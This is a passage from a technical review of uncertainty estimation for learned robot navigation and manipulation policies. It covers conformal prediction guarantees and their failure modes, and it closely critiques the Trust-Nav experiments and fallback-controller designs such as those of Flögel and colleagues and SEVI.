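Guyer and Dietterich also use the method in reverse, to correct a probability. Suppose their network estimates a 10 per cent chance that the robot's final reward will fall below the user's target. For each of the 99 calibration runs, they check whether the final reward fell below the 10th percentile the network predicted for that run. If it did in 18 runs, the corrected estimate is 18/100 + 1/200, or 18.5 per cent.

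All these guarantees are averages over situations. The motion model with poor intervals on wet floors would satisfy a 90 per cent guarantee, since its overall coverage was 90 per cent. The guarantees are also averages over possible calibration sets. With 99 episodes per set, the true coverage varies between sets with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so an unlucky set might give 85 per cent.

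A conformal alarm can keep its guaranteed false-alarm rate and still miss most collisions. An engineer could record the highest action variance in each of 99 collision-free runs of a finished Trust-Nav policy and use the 90th smallest value as the alarm threshold. At most 10 per cent of new collision-free runs would then set off the alarm. This guarantee would hold even if the variance were a random number, but the alarm would then also go off in only about 10 per cent of the runs that ended in a collision. Römer and colleagues set their thresholds from successful runs in this way, as does *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, which acknowledges that a bound on missed failures would require data from failures.

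### When the policy or the building changes

The proof requires the calibration episodes and the new one to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling their order would not change the probability of any set of results. This holds when a policy whose training is finished drives in buildings drawn at random from the same collection. If a robot is calibrated in offices without glass doors and then sent to one with several, the episodes are not exchangeable, and its score in the new office is no longer equally likely to have any rank among the calibration scores.

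Exchangeability also fails when the policy keeps learning, because new actions lead to new situations and new errors. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes how policy optimisation makes later data and calibration data depend on each other. In principle, calibration can give more weight to cases that resemble those the new policy will meet, but the weights are hard to compute for high-dimensional inputs such as images.

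*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding the conformal margin to a controller can break the guarantee. Its example amounts to a robot at a distance *x* from a wall, where *x* is between 0 and 1. In the robot's model, a command *u* moves the robot away from the wall at speed *u*, but in reality it moves the robot towards the wall at speed (1 + *x*)*u*.

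During calibration, the robot always receives the command −1, which takes it away from the wall, so every run is safe. If each run lasts one unit of time and the error target is 10 per cent, the conformal margin for the model's error in speed is about 6.2. The engineer now builds a controller that allows for this error by requiring

*u* + *x* ≥ 6.2

so that the robot moves away quickly when it is close to the wall. Since *x* is at most 1, the command is at least 5.2. The real robot therefore drives at the wall and hits it within 0.14 units of time in every run. The margin was correct for the calibration controller, but the new commands are larger and make the model's error larger too.

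Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues avoid this by changing the controller gradually. They collect new calibration data after each change and limit how much the model's error can grow from one controller to the next. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes a related remedy, which is to widen the intervals. This preserves coverage as long as the new conditions stay within a known statistical distance of the old ones, but that distance is not known when a robot enters an unknown building.

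Even a policy that no longer changes needs calibration data from its own runs. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports an attempt to save effort by calibrating an alarm on the human demonstrations used to train the policy. The policy's own movements took it into slightly different situations, and the alarm flagged successful runs as failures.

#### Adjusting the threshold while the robot runs

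Adaptive conformal prediction tries to keep up with changing conditions by updating the error level after every step:

α(next) = α(now) + η × (target − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the true value fell outside the last interval and 0 otherwise, and η sets how fast the level adjusts. With a target of 0.05, a starting level of 0.05 and η = 0.02, a miss lowers the level to 0.031, which widens the next interval, while a hit raises it to 0.051, which narrows the interval slightly.

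This method does not require exchangeability, but it guarantees only the average miss rate over a long run. After 1,000 steps with these settings, at most 5.35 per cent of intervals will have missed the true value. That allows up to 53 misses, which may all occur at doorways. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues note that such methods generally do not give probabilistic guarantees for control.

Three misses in a row would push the level below zero, making the interval infinitely wide. In *CoCoNav* (2026), the standard adaptive method repeatedly reached infinite uncertainty in simulated crowds whose behaviour differed from the calibration data. A planner cannot treat any path as safe when the uncertainty is infinite. Two versions that kept the uncertainty bounded had a success rate of 100 per cent.

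### Error targets and results in 2026

*CPNAV* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal prediction to a robot that searches unfamiliar homes for an object such as a chair. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text, scores each possible move, and the robot discards moves that score below a low threshold. This threshold comes from the lowest score along the best successful route in each of 500 simulated episodes. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) uses a similar model to choose among a robot arm's possible actions. The robot asks the user when several actions remain plausible, and requests a correction when none does.

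*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros et al., 2026) puts a conformal bound on the error of a learned motion model and checks whether any position within the bound is unsafe. *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026) uses the adaptive conformal method to keep wheeled robots and drones away from obstacles.

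| Work | What the guarantee covers | Error target | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chen and colleagues, simulation | Keeping a route to the goal | 30% | Reached the goal in 86% and 77% of episodes on two sets of homes |
| Chen and colleagues, real apartments | Keeping a route to the goal | 45% | Reached the goal in 20 of 24 trials |
| Yuan and colleagues | Keeping every correct option | 15% | Met the target on 40 test cases per task |
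| Ma and colleagues | Model error over a whole run | 10% | Lower bounds on safety that depend on the length of the run |
| Zhou and colleagues | Safety condition, long-run average | 5% | No collisions in 100 simulated runs per condition |

Chen and colleagues' guarantee does not cover collisions, which the robot avoids by using its depth camera, so glass doors remain a danger. The success rates are also weak evidence for the guarantee, because the robot exceeded the guaranteed rates even without calibration. It reached the goal in 81 per cent of episodes on the first set of homes, where the guarantee was 70 per cent, and in 16 of the 24 real trials, where it was 55 per cent. The results do show that discarding low-scoring moves helped the search. For the real apartments, Chen and colleagues calibrated in simulation, so the guarantee there assumes that simulated and real homes are exchangeable.

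Yuan and colleagues repeat the calibration each time the policy learns from corrections, because learning changes its actions. With 40 test cases, a measured coverage of 85 per cent has a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points, so their result is compatible with a true coverage somewhat below the target.

Ma and colleagues make the most direct statement about safety. After calibrating on up to 1,000 runs, they test 2,000 new ones and compute a lower bound on the probability that a whole run is safe:

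(share of runs that pass − √(ln(2/δ) / (2*N*))) × (1 − α) × (1 − δ)

Here *N* is 2,000, α is the error target of 0.1, and δ, which they set to 0.05, allows for an unrepresentative sample of starting positions. If all 2,000 runs pass, the bound is 0.97 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 83 per cent. The true probability may be much higher, but the method cannot certify more with these settings. In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, their policy had a high guaranteed probability of safety for at least 50 steps, while none of the other methods had a useful guarantee beyond 20. Two rival methods also did well in tests with simulated drones, but only because the drones had learned to stay almost where they were.

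Zhou and colleagues' controller had no collisions under any of three kinds of random disturbance. Without an uncertainty margin, the wheeled robot collided in every run and the drone stayed safe in 40 to 45 per cent of runs. The disturbances were small and continual, which gave the adaptive method plenty of errors to learn from. A robot meeting its first glass door would not have had such errors to learn from. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) instead trains a network to predict the necessary margin as the robot moves among people. The robot fell just short of its 99 per cent safety target because the network's predictions were imperfect.

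## What the simulator experiments with variational policies show

Researchers have tested variational navigation policies mainly by adding noise to a simulated robot's sensors and measuring its reward. Pedraza and Dera did this in 2023 with a Bayesian actor-critic, the predecessor of Trust-Nav. They trained it and a deterministic version on noise-free images in Gazebo, a robot simulator, and then added Gaussian noise to the images. The deterministic robot then earned much less reward, while the Bayesian robot earned almost as much as before. They published these results as reward curves without numbers, and did not check whether the action variance rose with the noise.

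Bockrath and colleagues tested Trust-Nav in the same simulator with more kinds of disturbance, and they did measure the variance. Their baseline, Det-Nav, has the same ten layers but a single number for each weight. They trained both policies without noise for 200 episodes of at most 1,500 steps, then ran them for 200 episodes per test condition.

One disturbance adds independent Gaussian noise to each input value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other is an adversarial attack, which shifts every input value by the same amount, using the policy's gradient to choose whether each value moves up or down. The level in the table is the standard deviation of the noise or the size of the shift.

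| Disturbance | Level | Trust-Nav average | Trust-Nav maximum | Det-Nav average | Det-Nav maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian | 0.0001 | 916.3 | 916.7 | 836.9 | 846.2 |
| Gaussian | 0.001 | 915.3 | 915.4 | 832.7 | 838.8 |
| Gaussian | 0.1 | 913.6 | 914.3 | 825.6 | 832.3 |
| Gaussian | 0.2 | 913.4 | 913.9 | 812.4 | 808.9 |
| Gaussian | 0.3 | 913.1 | 912.9 | 774.1 | 771.2 |
| Gaussian | 0.4 | 912.9 | 909.8 | 734.5 | 730.7 |
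| Gaussian | 0.5 | 911.4 | 909.0 | 682.9 | 683.2 |
| Attack | 0.0001 | 918.2 | 921.3 | 879.0 | 883.7 |
| Attack | 0.001 | 917.2 | 918.5 | 868.5 | 877.6 |
| Attack | 0.01 | 916.5 | 917.8 | 863.3 | 873.4 |
| Attack | 0.05 | 913.7 | 915.8 | 862.2 | 868.8 |
| Attack | 0.1 | 880.3 | 886.3 | 818.4 | 853.1 |

Trust-Nav's average is at least 39 points higher than Det-Nav's in all twelve conditions. Gaussian noise hardly affects Trust-Nav, even at a level that lowers Det-Nav's average by 154 points.

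### Inconsistencies in the rewards

Some of the percentage drops in average reward that Bockrath and colleagues report do not match their tables. They also round the attack results, reporting a fall from 920 to 880 for Trust-Nav and from 900 to 850 for Det-Nav.

| Fall in average reward | Stated percentage | From the round numbers | From the tables |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust-Nav, Gaussian noise | 0.5% | – | 0.5% |
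| Det-Nav, Gaussian noise | 14% | – | 18.4% |
| Trust-Nav, attack | 8% | 4.3% | 4.1% |
| Det-Nav, attack | 18% | 5.6% | 6.9% |

The last column measures each fall from the lowest disturbance level. Measuring from a clean environment would not explain the differences, because Det-Nav's clean reward would have to be 794 for a 14 per cent fall to 682.9 but 998 for an 18 per cent fall to 818.4. The tables therefore support a large advantage for Trust-Nav under Gaussian noise but a much smaller one under attack, where Trust-Nav lost 38 points and Det-Nav lost 61.

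Even that smaller advantage is uncertain. A disturbance of 0.0001 should make almost no difference, so Det-Nav should earn about the same with Gaussian noise at that level as under attack. But it averages 836.9 with the noise and 879.0 under attack. This 42-point gap is much larger than the spreads of 5 to 11 points that Bockrath and colleagues report for Det-Nav's averages, and about two thirds of the fall they attribute to the attack.

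In six of the 14 pairs for Gaussian noise, the average is higher than the maximum, which is impossible if both describe the same episodes. The differences are less than 4 points, so smoothing or averaging over different runs might explain them. It is also unclear whether the policies had stopped learning. Bockrath and colleagues say that they added noise only after training, but they describe the reward in the clean test environment as rising during training.

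### Reward and collisions

The experiments do not report how often the robots crashed, and the reward does not reveal it. Suppose a robot moves forward 969 times and turns 531 times without a collision. With no mapping bonus, it earns 916 points. With an average bonus of 0.2 per move, it would earn about 1,216, and three collisions would bring it back to about 916. (This assumes that a run continues after a collision. The scale of the published reward plot extends to −2,500, whereas a single run that ended at its first collision could not fall much below −250.)

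Even Trust-Nav's 5-point fall under Gaussian noise could therefore mean ten more collisions in 200 runs. Det-Nav's 154-point fall could mean one or two more collisions per run, or about 140 forward moves replaced by turns. Counting collisions would show how much of each fall they caused.

### Where the robustness comes from

Even when the disturbance was negligible, Trust-Nav beat Det-Nav by 79 points in one set of tests and 39 in the other. Part of this advantage may come from better training. Bockrath and colleagues tuned the learning rates separately, using 0.0002 for Trust-Nav and 0.001 for Det-Nav. They reasonably argue that forcing both networks to use the same rate could put one at a disadvantage. But the comparison then doesn't show that the distributions over weights account for the whole difference.

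The variance probably does not help Trust-Nav choose better actions during the tests, because under the Taylor rule it never changes the mean action. If the robot follows the mean action, it drives the same way with or without the variance. If it samples from the distribution of actions, a higher variance makes its driving more random.

The robustness must then come mostly from training. The KL term discourages large weights, which could make the policy less sensitive to noise, and random actions may give the robot more varied experience. A deterministic network trained with a similar weight penalty and similarly random actions would be a better comparison.

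Propagating a variance through the policy can improve training even if nobody uses the variance as a warning. *P3* (Yan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trains a humanoid robot whose encoder turns sensor readings into a distribution over a compact description of the surroundings. Standard training draws one sample from this distribution, which makes policy updates noisy. *P3* instead uses a formula to pass the mean and variance through the policy, and training converged in over 20 per cent fewer steps.

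Yan and colleagues use a policy with ordinary weights, so its propagated variance reflects uncertainty about the surroundings. Their method adds exploration noise separately at the end, whereas Trust-Nav uses one variance for both uncertainty and exploration. They warn that ignoring covariances between units can make the propagated variance too small, and they finish training with a short phase that uses 15 samples at a time.

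### Variance and the signal-to-noise ratio

Robustness concerns how well the robot drives in noise. Self-assessment concerns whether its variance rises when it is likely to drive badly. To test self-assessment, Bockrath and colleagues averaged the action variance over all test frames at each disturbance level and subtracted the average for clean frames. They plotted the result against the signal-to-noise ratio,

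10 log₁₀(signal energy / noise energy)

which engineers measure in decibels (dB). At 20 dB, the signal has 100 times the energy of the noise. Bockrath and colleagues report that the variance rises sharply below about 20 dB, and that the difference between high and low ratios is statistically significant (*p* < 0.01).

A statistically significant rise in variance is not necessarily large. With 1,000 independent pairs of clean and noisy frames, the Wilcoxon test would typically give a significant result if the variance rose in 55 per cent of pairs and fell in the rest by similar amounts. Subtracting the clean average also makes the size of the rise hard to judge, because a rise of 0.02 would be large if the clean variance were 0.01 but small if it were 0.4.

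The reward tables suggest a better test, which is to compare the variance under Gaussian noise and under attack at a disturbance of 0.1. Because the inputs lie between 0 and 1, a disturbance of that size gives a signal-to-noise ratio of at most 20 dB in either case. Five of the seven Gaussian levels are therefore in the range where the variance is supposed to rise, but only the strongest attack is. From the lowest level to 0.1, Trust-Nav's reward fell by 2.7 points under Gaussian noise and by 37.9 under attack. A variance that tracked failure should therefore be much higher under the attack, although the signal-to-noise ratio is about the same.

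The variance should also stay low as Gaussian noise increases from 0.1 to 0.5, because the average reward falls by only 0.2 per cent even though the noise energy grows 25-fold. If the variance rises sharply anyway, it indicates noise rather than failure. Bockrath and colleagues plot the variance for both disturbances but do not tabulate it. They describe the rise in one place as a general effect of low signal-to-noise ratios, and in another they link it to strong attacks and falling reward. A link to falling reward would be better evidence of self-assessment, but it would rest mainly on one attack level, because the reward barely fell at the others.

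#### Why noise can raise the variance

The way Trust-Nav computes its variance suggests that the variance will respond to noise. In the first layer, a neuron's variance is the weight variance times the sum of the squared inputs. Noise makes this sum larger on average, even if it does not change which action is best. The table shows the effect for a 5 × 5 filter with a weight variance of 0.04 and Gaussian noise of 0.5, assuming the noisy values are not clipped.

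| Scene | Value of each pixel | First-layer variance, clean | First-layer variance, noisy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wall close ahead | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Open hall | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| Average | – | 0.33 | 0.58 |

Noise raises the average variance, so a plot of averages would look as though the network detected worse conditions. But with or without noise, the variance is higher in the open hall than in front of the wall, so an alarm based on it would go off in the wrong place. Trust-Nav may not have this fault, because later layers may change the ranking, but the example shows why we can't tell from averages for each noise level whether the variance flags individual dangerous decisions.

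A learned model of a robot's motion can have a similar problem. In an episode that *Learning from World Feedback* (2026) presents as representative, the motion model's uncertainty was high in open space, while signals based on laser distance readings were high near boundaries. A learned risk predictor responded immediately before contact. The motion model's uncertainty is about motion rather than action, but plotting Trust-Nav's variance on a map of the building would be an easy way to check for the same fault.

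#### An attack that may target the variance

The attack could raise the variance more directly. Bockrath and colleagues compute its direction from the log-likelihood of the action, which they also use in training. If the robot takes its mean action, the term for the distance from the mean is zero, so to a first approximation a small change in the input can affect the log-likelihood only through the variance. An attack that makes the action less likely would therefore raise the variance, and the higher variance would show only that the attack had worked.

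The published formula has the opposite sign. It changes the input to make the action more likely, which would lower the variance in this case. The code may use the negative log-likelihood instead, as attacks of this type usually do. If the robot samples its actions, they differ from the mean, so the attack also shifts the mean.

This also complicates the comparison of rewards. Det-Nav has no propagated variance, so an attack on it probably acts on the choice of action. An attack on Trust-Nav partly changes the variance, which doesn't affect its mean action. The same change to each pixel may therefore do more harm to Det-Nav.

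### Camera images or laser readings

How realistic the noise is depends on which of Bockrath and colleagues' two descriptions of the input applies. The published examples of noisy inputs are depth images. If the input is a depth image, 5 × 5 filters can average out much of the noise on a flat wall, because all 25 pixels show nearly the same distance. This could help explain why Trust-Nav copes so well with noise.

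If the input is instead laser readings and an estimated position, noise could also shift the estimated position. In either case, if an input of 1 means 4 metres, a noise level of 0.5 means each distance reading is typically off by 2 metres. Bockrath and colleagues chose the levels to reflect noise reported for common robot sensors, but a sensor with errors that large would probably be broken.

Independent noise on every reading is also easy to detect without a Bayesian policy, for example by checking whether neighbouring pixels on a wall disagree. The simulator experiments do not cover errors like those from a glass door, which can produce a clean image with the wrong distances.

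### Did the robot slow down?

Bockrath and colleagues also report that the robot was more cautious under strong attacks, slowing down, hesitating before turns and sometimes not completing a manoeuvre, and that the action variance rose at those moments. This is their only evidence about individual moments, but they do not say how often it happened or compare it with how often the variance rose during normal driving.

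The robot cannot choose a lower speed, because each of its three moves has fixed forward and turning speeds. It can make slower progress by switching between moves, which may look like hesitation. If it samples its actions during tests, a higher variance would directly cause more switching. In the earlier example, where the outputs for "forward" and "left" have means of 1.0 and 0.2, raising each variance from 0.04 to 0.64 would increase the chance of turning left from 0.2 per cent to about 24 per cent.

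This would be random driving rather than caution, and it could be dangerous in a narrow corridor. If the robot instead follows the mean action, the attack might cause the hesitation by changing the preferred action from one image to the next. In either case, Trust-Nav has no rule that makes the robot act more cautiously when the variance is high.

*LM-X* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a two-armed robot that follows written instructions. The variance of its actions rose when an arm oscillated or hesitated and fell once the arm committed to grasping or releasing an object. In failed episodes the variance spiked repeatedly, while in successful ones it stayed lower and smoother after the start. The paper notes that plots of the variance do not establish a calibrated threshold, and it adds tests that use fixed labels, choose the threshold on separate validation data and measure how early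 the warning comes. Trust-Nav's recordings could support similar tests if they include the time of each collision.

### The case for Trust-Nav and the missing comparisons

Bockrath and colleagues mainly argue that Trust-Nav is practical: its variance comes from the policy itself, so it needs no extra sensors or repeated sampling, and the method could be applied to other robots. The experiments sensibly used the same network design for both policies and added noise only after training. The results show that this kind of policy can learn to drive well in simulation and keep most of its reward when its inputs deteriorate.

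They say that the method also outperforms Bayesian approaches based on sampling, but their experiments compare it only with Det-Nav. Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles would be the obvious comparisons, both for reward and for how well the variance predicts collisions. The experiments do not test calibration, and all of them are in simulation.

Their plans address some of these gaps. They propose more accurate ways of computing the variance, experiments on real robots, noise models based on real sensor data, and comparisons with other reinforcement learning methods that estimate uncertainty. Their code is public, but no independent replication seems to have appeared by December 2026.

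### Stronger tests on other robot policies

*Coherent Moment Propagation* (Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct recent test of moment propagation in robot policies. The flow-based policies it tests learn from demonstrations instead of rewards and form each action over several steps. After training, Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues fitted a distribution to the last layer's weights. They compared the propagated variance with the spread of actions from 6,000 sets of weights drawn from that distribution.

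On three simulated tasks, BayesDiff, an earlier method, recovered only 6 to 23 per cent of this reference variance. It treats the weights as independent of the partly formed action at each step, although the same weights produced that action. Suppose an error in the weights shifts the action by the same amount in each of ten steps, and the total shift has a variance of 1. Each step's shift then has a variance of 0.01, so adding the variances as if the steps were independent gives only 0.1. With more steps, the calculated variance shrinks towards zero, although the policy is no more certain.

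Two new versions that track this dependence came within 0.2 per cent of the reference. Trust-Nav does not have this particular fault, because each layer has its own weights and the image passes through them once. But the comparison shows how far a propagated variance can be from the quantity it is meant to approximate, and how engineers can measure the difference.

Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues also tested whether the variance could warn of failure. On nine simulated household tasks, the better of their two versions correctly classified 79 per cent of runs as successes or failures. The policy succeeded in 30 to 70 per cent of attempts at each task, so always predicting the more common outcome would be right up to 70 per cent of the time. The other version, which uses a straight-line approximation as Trust-Nav does, performed worse, which they attribute to errors in that approximation. The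 better version took 1.85 seconds per decision on this policy, which would be too slow for a robot approaching a glass door at normal speed.

Even an accurate variance may be the wrong measure when several actions are safe. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* uses entropy instead, because successful runs can include very different actions for the same observation. Suppose half the headings sampled at the pillar are 30 degrees to the left and half are 30 degrees to the right. The variance is 900. If the headings are only 10 degrees to either side, the variance falls to 100, but the entropy is the same because there are still two equally likely choices. Trust-Nav's single Gaussian can't represent two separate choices of heading, so it would need a different output for entropy to help.

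Engineers who only need to detect unfamiliar inputs can measure unfamiliarity directly. Keller and colleagues compared a policy's internal description of a new observation with those of its training examples. Computing this score was up to about 50 times faster than using the disagreement between two policies. Separate scores for the camera image, the instruction and the robot's state could also show which input was unfamiliar, whereas Trust-Nav's action variance combines the effects of all its inputs.

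## Slowing down, switching controller or stopping when the robot is unsure

A rule that makes a robot more cautious when it is unsure needs an uncertainty score, a threshold, and an alternative action for when the score crosses the threshold. A wheeled robot alone in a building can usually stop. In a crowd, people may walk into a robot that stands still, and an aeroplane cannot stop in flight, so the alternative action can be harder to design than the score and threshold.

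### Slowing down before a possible collision

Early rules of this kind relied on a network that predicts the probability of a collision. According to Flögel and colleagues, these systems combined the predictor with a planner and estimated the predictor's uncertainty using dropout and several networks trained on resampled data. One of them controlled a small quadrotor and a radio-controlled car. The robots had to collide with things to learn what leads to a collision, so the planner kept them slow until the predictor's uncertainty fell, to make early collisions gentle.

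For example, suppose a planner gains *v* points for driving at speed *v* and loses 12.5 × *v*² × *P*, where *P* is the predicted collision probability plus two standard deviations. The best speed is then 1/(25*P*).

| Place | Predicted probability | Standard deviation | *P* | Best speed (m/s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar corridor | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| Unfamiliar doorway | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.2 |

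The predicted probability is the same in both places, but the robot goes through the doorway at a fifth of the speed, so a collision there would have a twenty-fifth of the energy. This rule needs no threshold because the speed falls smoothly as the uncertainty grows.

Flögel and colleagues object that a predicted collision probability may be uncertain, and that it does not show how unsure the policy is about its action. They also point out that slowing down is not always safe when people nearby move fast. Their system therefore monitors the policy and switches to a different controller.

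### Switching to a cautious controller

Flögel and colleagues trained a policy that steers a simulated robot among people by choosing a speed and a change of heading. Letting the policy's variance depend on the scene made training unstable, because a policy with a large variance acts almost at random and then learns from the poor results. They capped the variance and added a penalty that pulls it towards zero, increasing the penalty's weight during training.

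In a scenario with random start and goal positions, standard PPO reached the goal in 80 per cent of runs. With a scene-dependent variance but no penalty, the policy never reached it. The penalty raised the success rate to 60 per cent, and adding dropout during training raised it to 99 per cent.

Training with the penalty pushes this variance towards zero however random the surroundings are. This weakens the case for treating the variance as aleatoric uncertainty, as Flögel and colleagues do.

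One study compared Monte Carlo dropout, using 20 passes, with a deep ensemble of 20 networks. For both, it split the variance of the action into epistemic and aleatoric parts. It also scored how much the network's internal representation of the scene varied between passes.

For these tests, the policies trained only on swapping places with one person. Flögel and colleagues then added noise to the observations or to the robot's movements, made the person move up to eight times as fast, or added more people. The table shows how much each score rose per unit of disturbance, relative to its undisturbed value.

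| Score | Method | Observation noise | Action noise | Faster people | More people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epistemic, heading | Dropout | 2.00 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Epistemic, heading | Ensemble | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Aleatoric, heading | Dropout | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.90 |
| Aleatoric, heading | Ensemble | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Scene description | Dropout | 1.84 | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
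| Scene description | Ensemble | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.38 |

The strongest observation noise had a level of 2, so dropout's epistemic score for the heading reached five times its undisturbed value. The ensemble's score reached only 1.4 times its undisturbed value. (One more person is not comparable with one more unit of noise, so the columns cannot be compared with each other.)

Flögel and colleagues conclude that dropout is more sensitive than the ensemble and better at separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. The table largely supports the first conclusion but not the second. Observation noise should mainly raise aleatoric uncertainty, yet dropout's epistemic score rose 3.5 times as fast as its aleatoric score. They acknowledge that the two are correlated and explain that a noisy scene is also unfamiliar to a policy with such simple training.

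There is some evidence that dropout's scene score identifies dangerous moments, which a sensitive score does not necessarily do. Under action noise and with faster people, the score was higher one step before a collision than at the closest approach in runs without a collision. The ensemble's score showed no such difference. Action variance stayed low when the robot came close to a person, which is a reason not to use it alone as an alarm.

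#### The rule and its results

The robot switches to the cautious controller when three conditions hold together:

- the epistemic uncertainty of the heading or the scene score is above its threshold
- a person is close, taking relative speed into account
- the robot is not already moving away from that person.

Flögel and colleagues average the scores over several steps to suppress brief spikes, which also delays the alarm. If a score jumps from 0.1 to 0.5 and stays there, a four-step average exceeds a threshold of 0.3 only on the third step at 0.5.

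The printed formula for closeness adds half the relative speed to the distance and requires the total to be below 0.9. A person approaching at 1 metre per second would have to come within 0.4 metres to trigger the switch, while someone approaching slowly could trigger it from farther away. Subtracting the speed term would make more sense, and the code may do that.

The cautious controller uses optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), a standard method that chooses a velocity assuming that everyone nearby also helps to avoid a collision. For extra safety, it treats people as 1.5 times as wide as they appear. The table shows the share of collisions that the switch prevented.

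| Disturbance | Dropout | Ensemble |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observation noise | 100% | 79% |
| Action noise | 6% | 0% |
| Faster people | 56% | 16% |
| More people | 81% | 59% |

Dropout did better in every case, but the switch barely helped under action noise. The noise may distort the cautious controller's commands as much as the policy's. This seems a likelier explanation than low sensitivity. At the strongest settings, dropout's scene score rose to 2.7 times its undisturbed value under action noise, compared with 2.4 times with faster people, where the switch prevented more than half of the collisions.

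These results do not show how much the uncertainty estimate contributed, because the rule also requires a person to be close. Testing this would require a comparison with a robot that switches whenever someone is close and approaching, whatever its uncertainty. If that robot prevented as many collisions, the uncertainty estimate would at best avoid some unnecessary switches. Flögel and colleagues do not report how often the robot switched when there was no danger.

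The simulation also gives the fallback controller an advantage, because the simulated people move according to a version of the same ORCA model. Real pedestrians may not cooperate in the way the controller is designed for.

#### What the settings imply for calibration

The rule used by Flögel and colleagues outputs either 0 or 1, which they call a probability of collision. The robot does not always collide when the output is 1, so the output is a warning rather than a calibrated probability.

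Flögel and colleagues set the thresholds by hand after studying how the scores responded to the same kinds of disturbance they used in the tests. For the scene score, the threshold is 0.3 with dropout and 0.0033 with the ensemble, partly because the two methods compute the score differently. Neither threshold is meaningful outside its own system. They acknowledge that this approach requires analysing the disturbances in advance, which is impossible for unexpected ones.

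The dropout rate also affects the size of the uncertainty. The policy trained with a rate of 10 per cent, but the uncertainty estimates used 50 per cent. In the earlier single-unit example, this change would raise the variance from 0.09 to 0.25 without any further training. Flögel and colleagues found that separating the two kinds of uncertainty depended on choosing this rate well. The rate therefore works as a sensitivity setting, and changing it would require new thresholds.

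They tried to turn the uncertainties into a real probability. A smooth function with hand-chosen settings did not work. They then trained a network on recorded runs to predict collisions from the uncertainties and how these changed over time. This network performed well only under action noise, the one disturbance under which the switch was almost useless.

One possible reason for this failure is that the same uncertainty score can correspond to different risks under different disturbances. Suppose a score of 0.4 precedes a collision 2 per cent of the time under observation noise and 20 per cent of the time among fast-moving people. If the calibration data contain equal numbers of both cases, a score of 0.4 will be converted to a risk of 11 per cent, which is too high under observation noise and too low among fast-moving people. An alarm based on the score can still work if the robot should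 switch controller in both cases, but it doesn't show how much risk the robot is taking.

### Uncertainty about the predicted risk

A newer design, *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026), again predicts the danger directly, and also estimates how uncertain that prediction is. Shithil and Liu apply it to robot arms that learn by trial. Before each action, a safety critic estimates the risk that a violation, such as excessive force, will follow. If the risk or the uncertainty is too high, a recovery policy takes over. They trained this policy beforehand on recordings of people steering the robot out of trouble.

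The critic needs only one pass through the network, which outputs four numbers, *m*, ν, α and β. A sigmoid turns the first into the risk. The epistemic variance of *m* is

β / (ν(α − 1))

where ν acts like the number of observations behind the estimate. With α = 3 and β = 1, raising ν from 1 to 10 lowers the variance from 0.5 to 0.05.

But ν is an output of the network, not a count of real observations. Training penalises a high ν where the prediction is wrong, but this does not guarantee a low ν in situations without data. To check whether the uncertainty falls with experience, Shithil and Liu trained the critic on 10, 50 and 100 per cent of 200 recordings from one region where failures occur, and tested it each time on the same 50 held-out recordings. The uncertainty fell as the training data increased, as epistemic uncertainty should, at least in that region.

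The risk discounts later violations, so it is not quite a probability of failure. If the discount factor is 0.95 per step, a violation certain to happen ten steps ahead has a risk of 0.60.

Shithil and Liu set both thresholds once for each task, using 50 successful and 50 failed held-out runs. For a real arm plugging in a USB connector, the thresholds were 0.65 for risk and 0.45 for variance. An action with a risk of 0.2 would go ahead if the variance were 0.1, but not if it were 0.6. Moving both thresholds by 20 per cent changed the success rate by less than 9 per cent in every task. Failures were probably rarer in use than in this half-and-half sample, which would make a larger share of the alarms false.

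#### Results on a real arm

In the USB task, the arm had to avoid parts of a computer's motherboard and limit its force. Each method trained in three separate three-hour sessions, and each final policy then made 50 attempts.

| Method | Success rate | Unsafe events per session |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No recovery policy | 71% | 56 |
| Ordinary safety critic | 68% | 35 |
| SEVI, risk only | 66% | 32 |
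| SEVI, risk or uncertainty | 83% | 15 |

The last three methods used the same recovery policy, so comparing them isolates the effect of the trigger. Adding uncertainty to SEVI's trigger halved the number of unsafe events and improved the final policy. This is stronger evidence than a rise in variance under noise, because acting on the estimate prevented unsafe events. The arm still had an unsafe event about every 12 minutes, and Shithil and Liu offer no formal guarantee.

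Uncertainty was much less useful as the only trigger. Average unsafe events over this task and two simulated ones totalled 776 without recovery, 626 with the risk trigger and 479 with both triggers. Shithil and Liu's percentages imply about 695 with uncertainty alone. A similar rule added to Trust-Nav would have only action variance as a trigger, since Trust-Nav does not predict collision risk.

SEVI's critic also became less reliable in unfamiliar conditions. When Shithil and Liu added distracting objects and rearranged the cables, the share of unsafe runs it detected fell from 82 to 57 per cent, although it still raised no alarm in 91 per cent of safe runs. It missed this many unsafe runs even though it remained fairly well calibrated. Its calibration error rose only slightly, from 0.07 to 0.09, while in the changed conditions dropout had an error of 0.13 and an ensemble 0.30.

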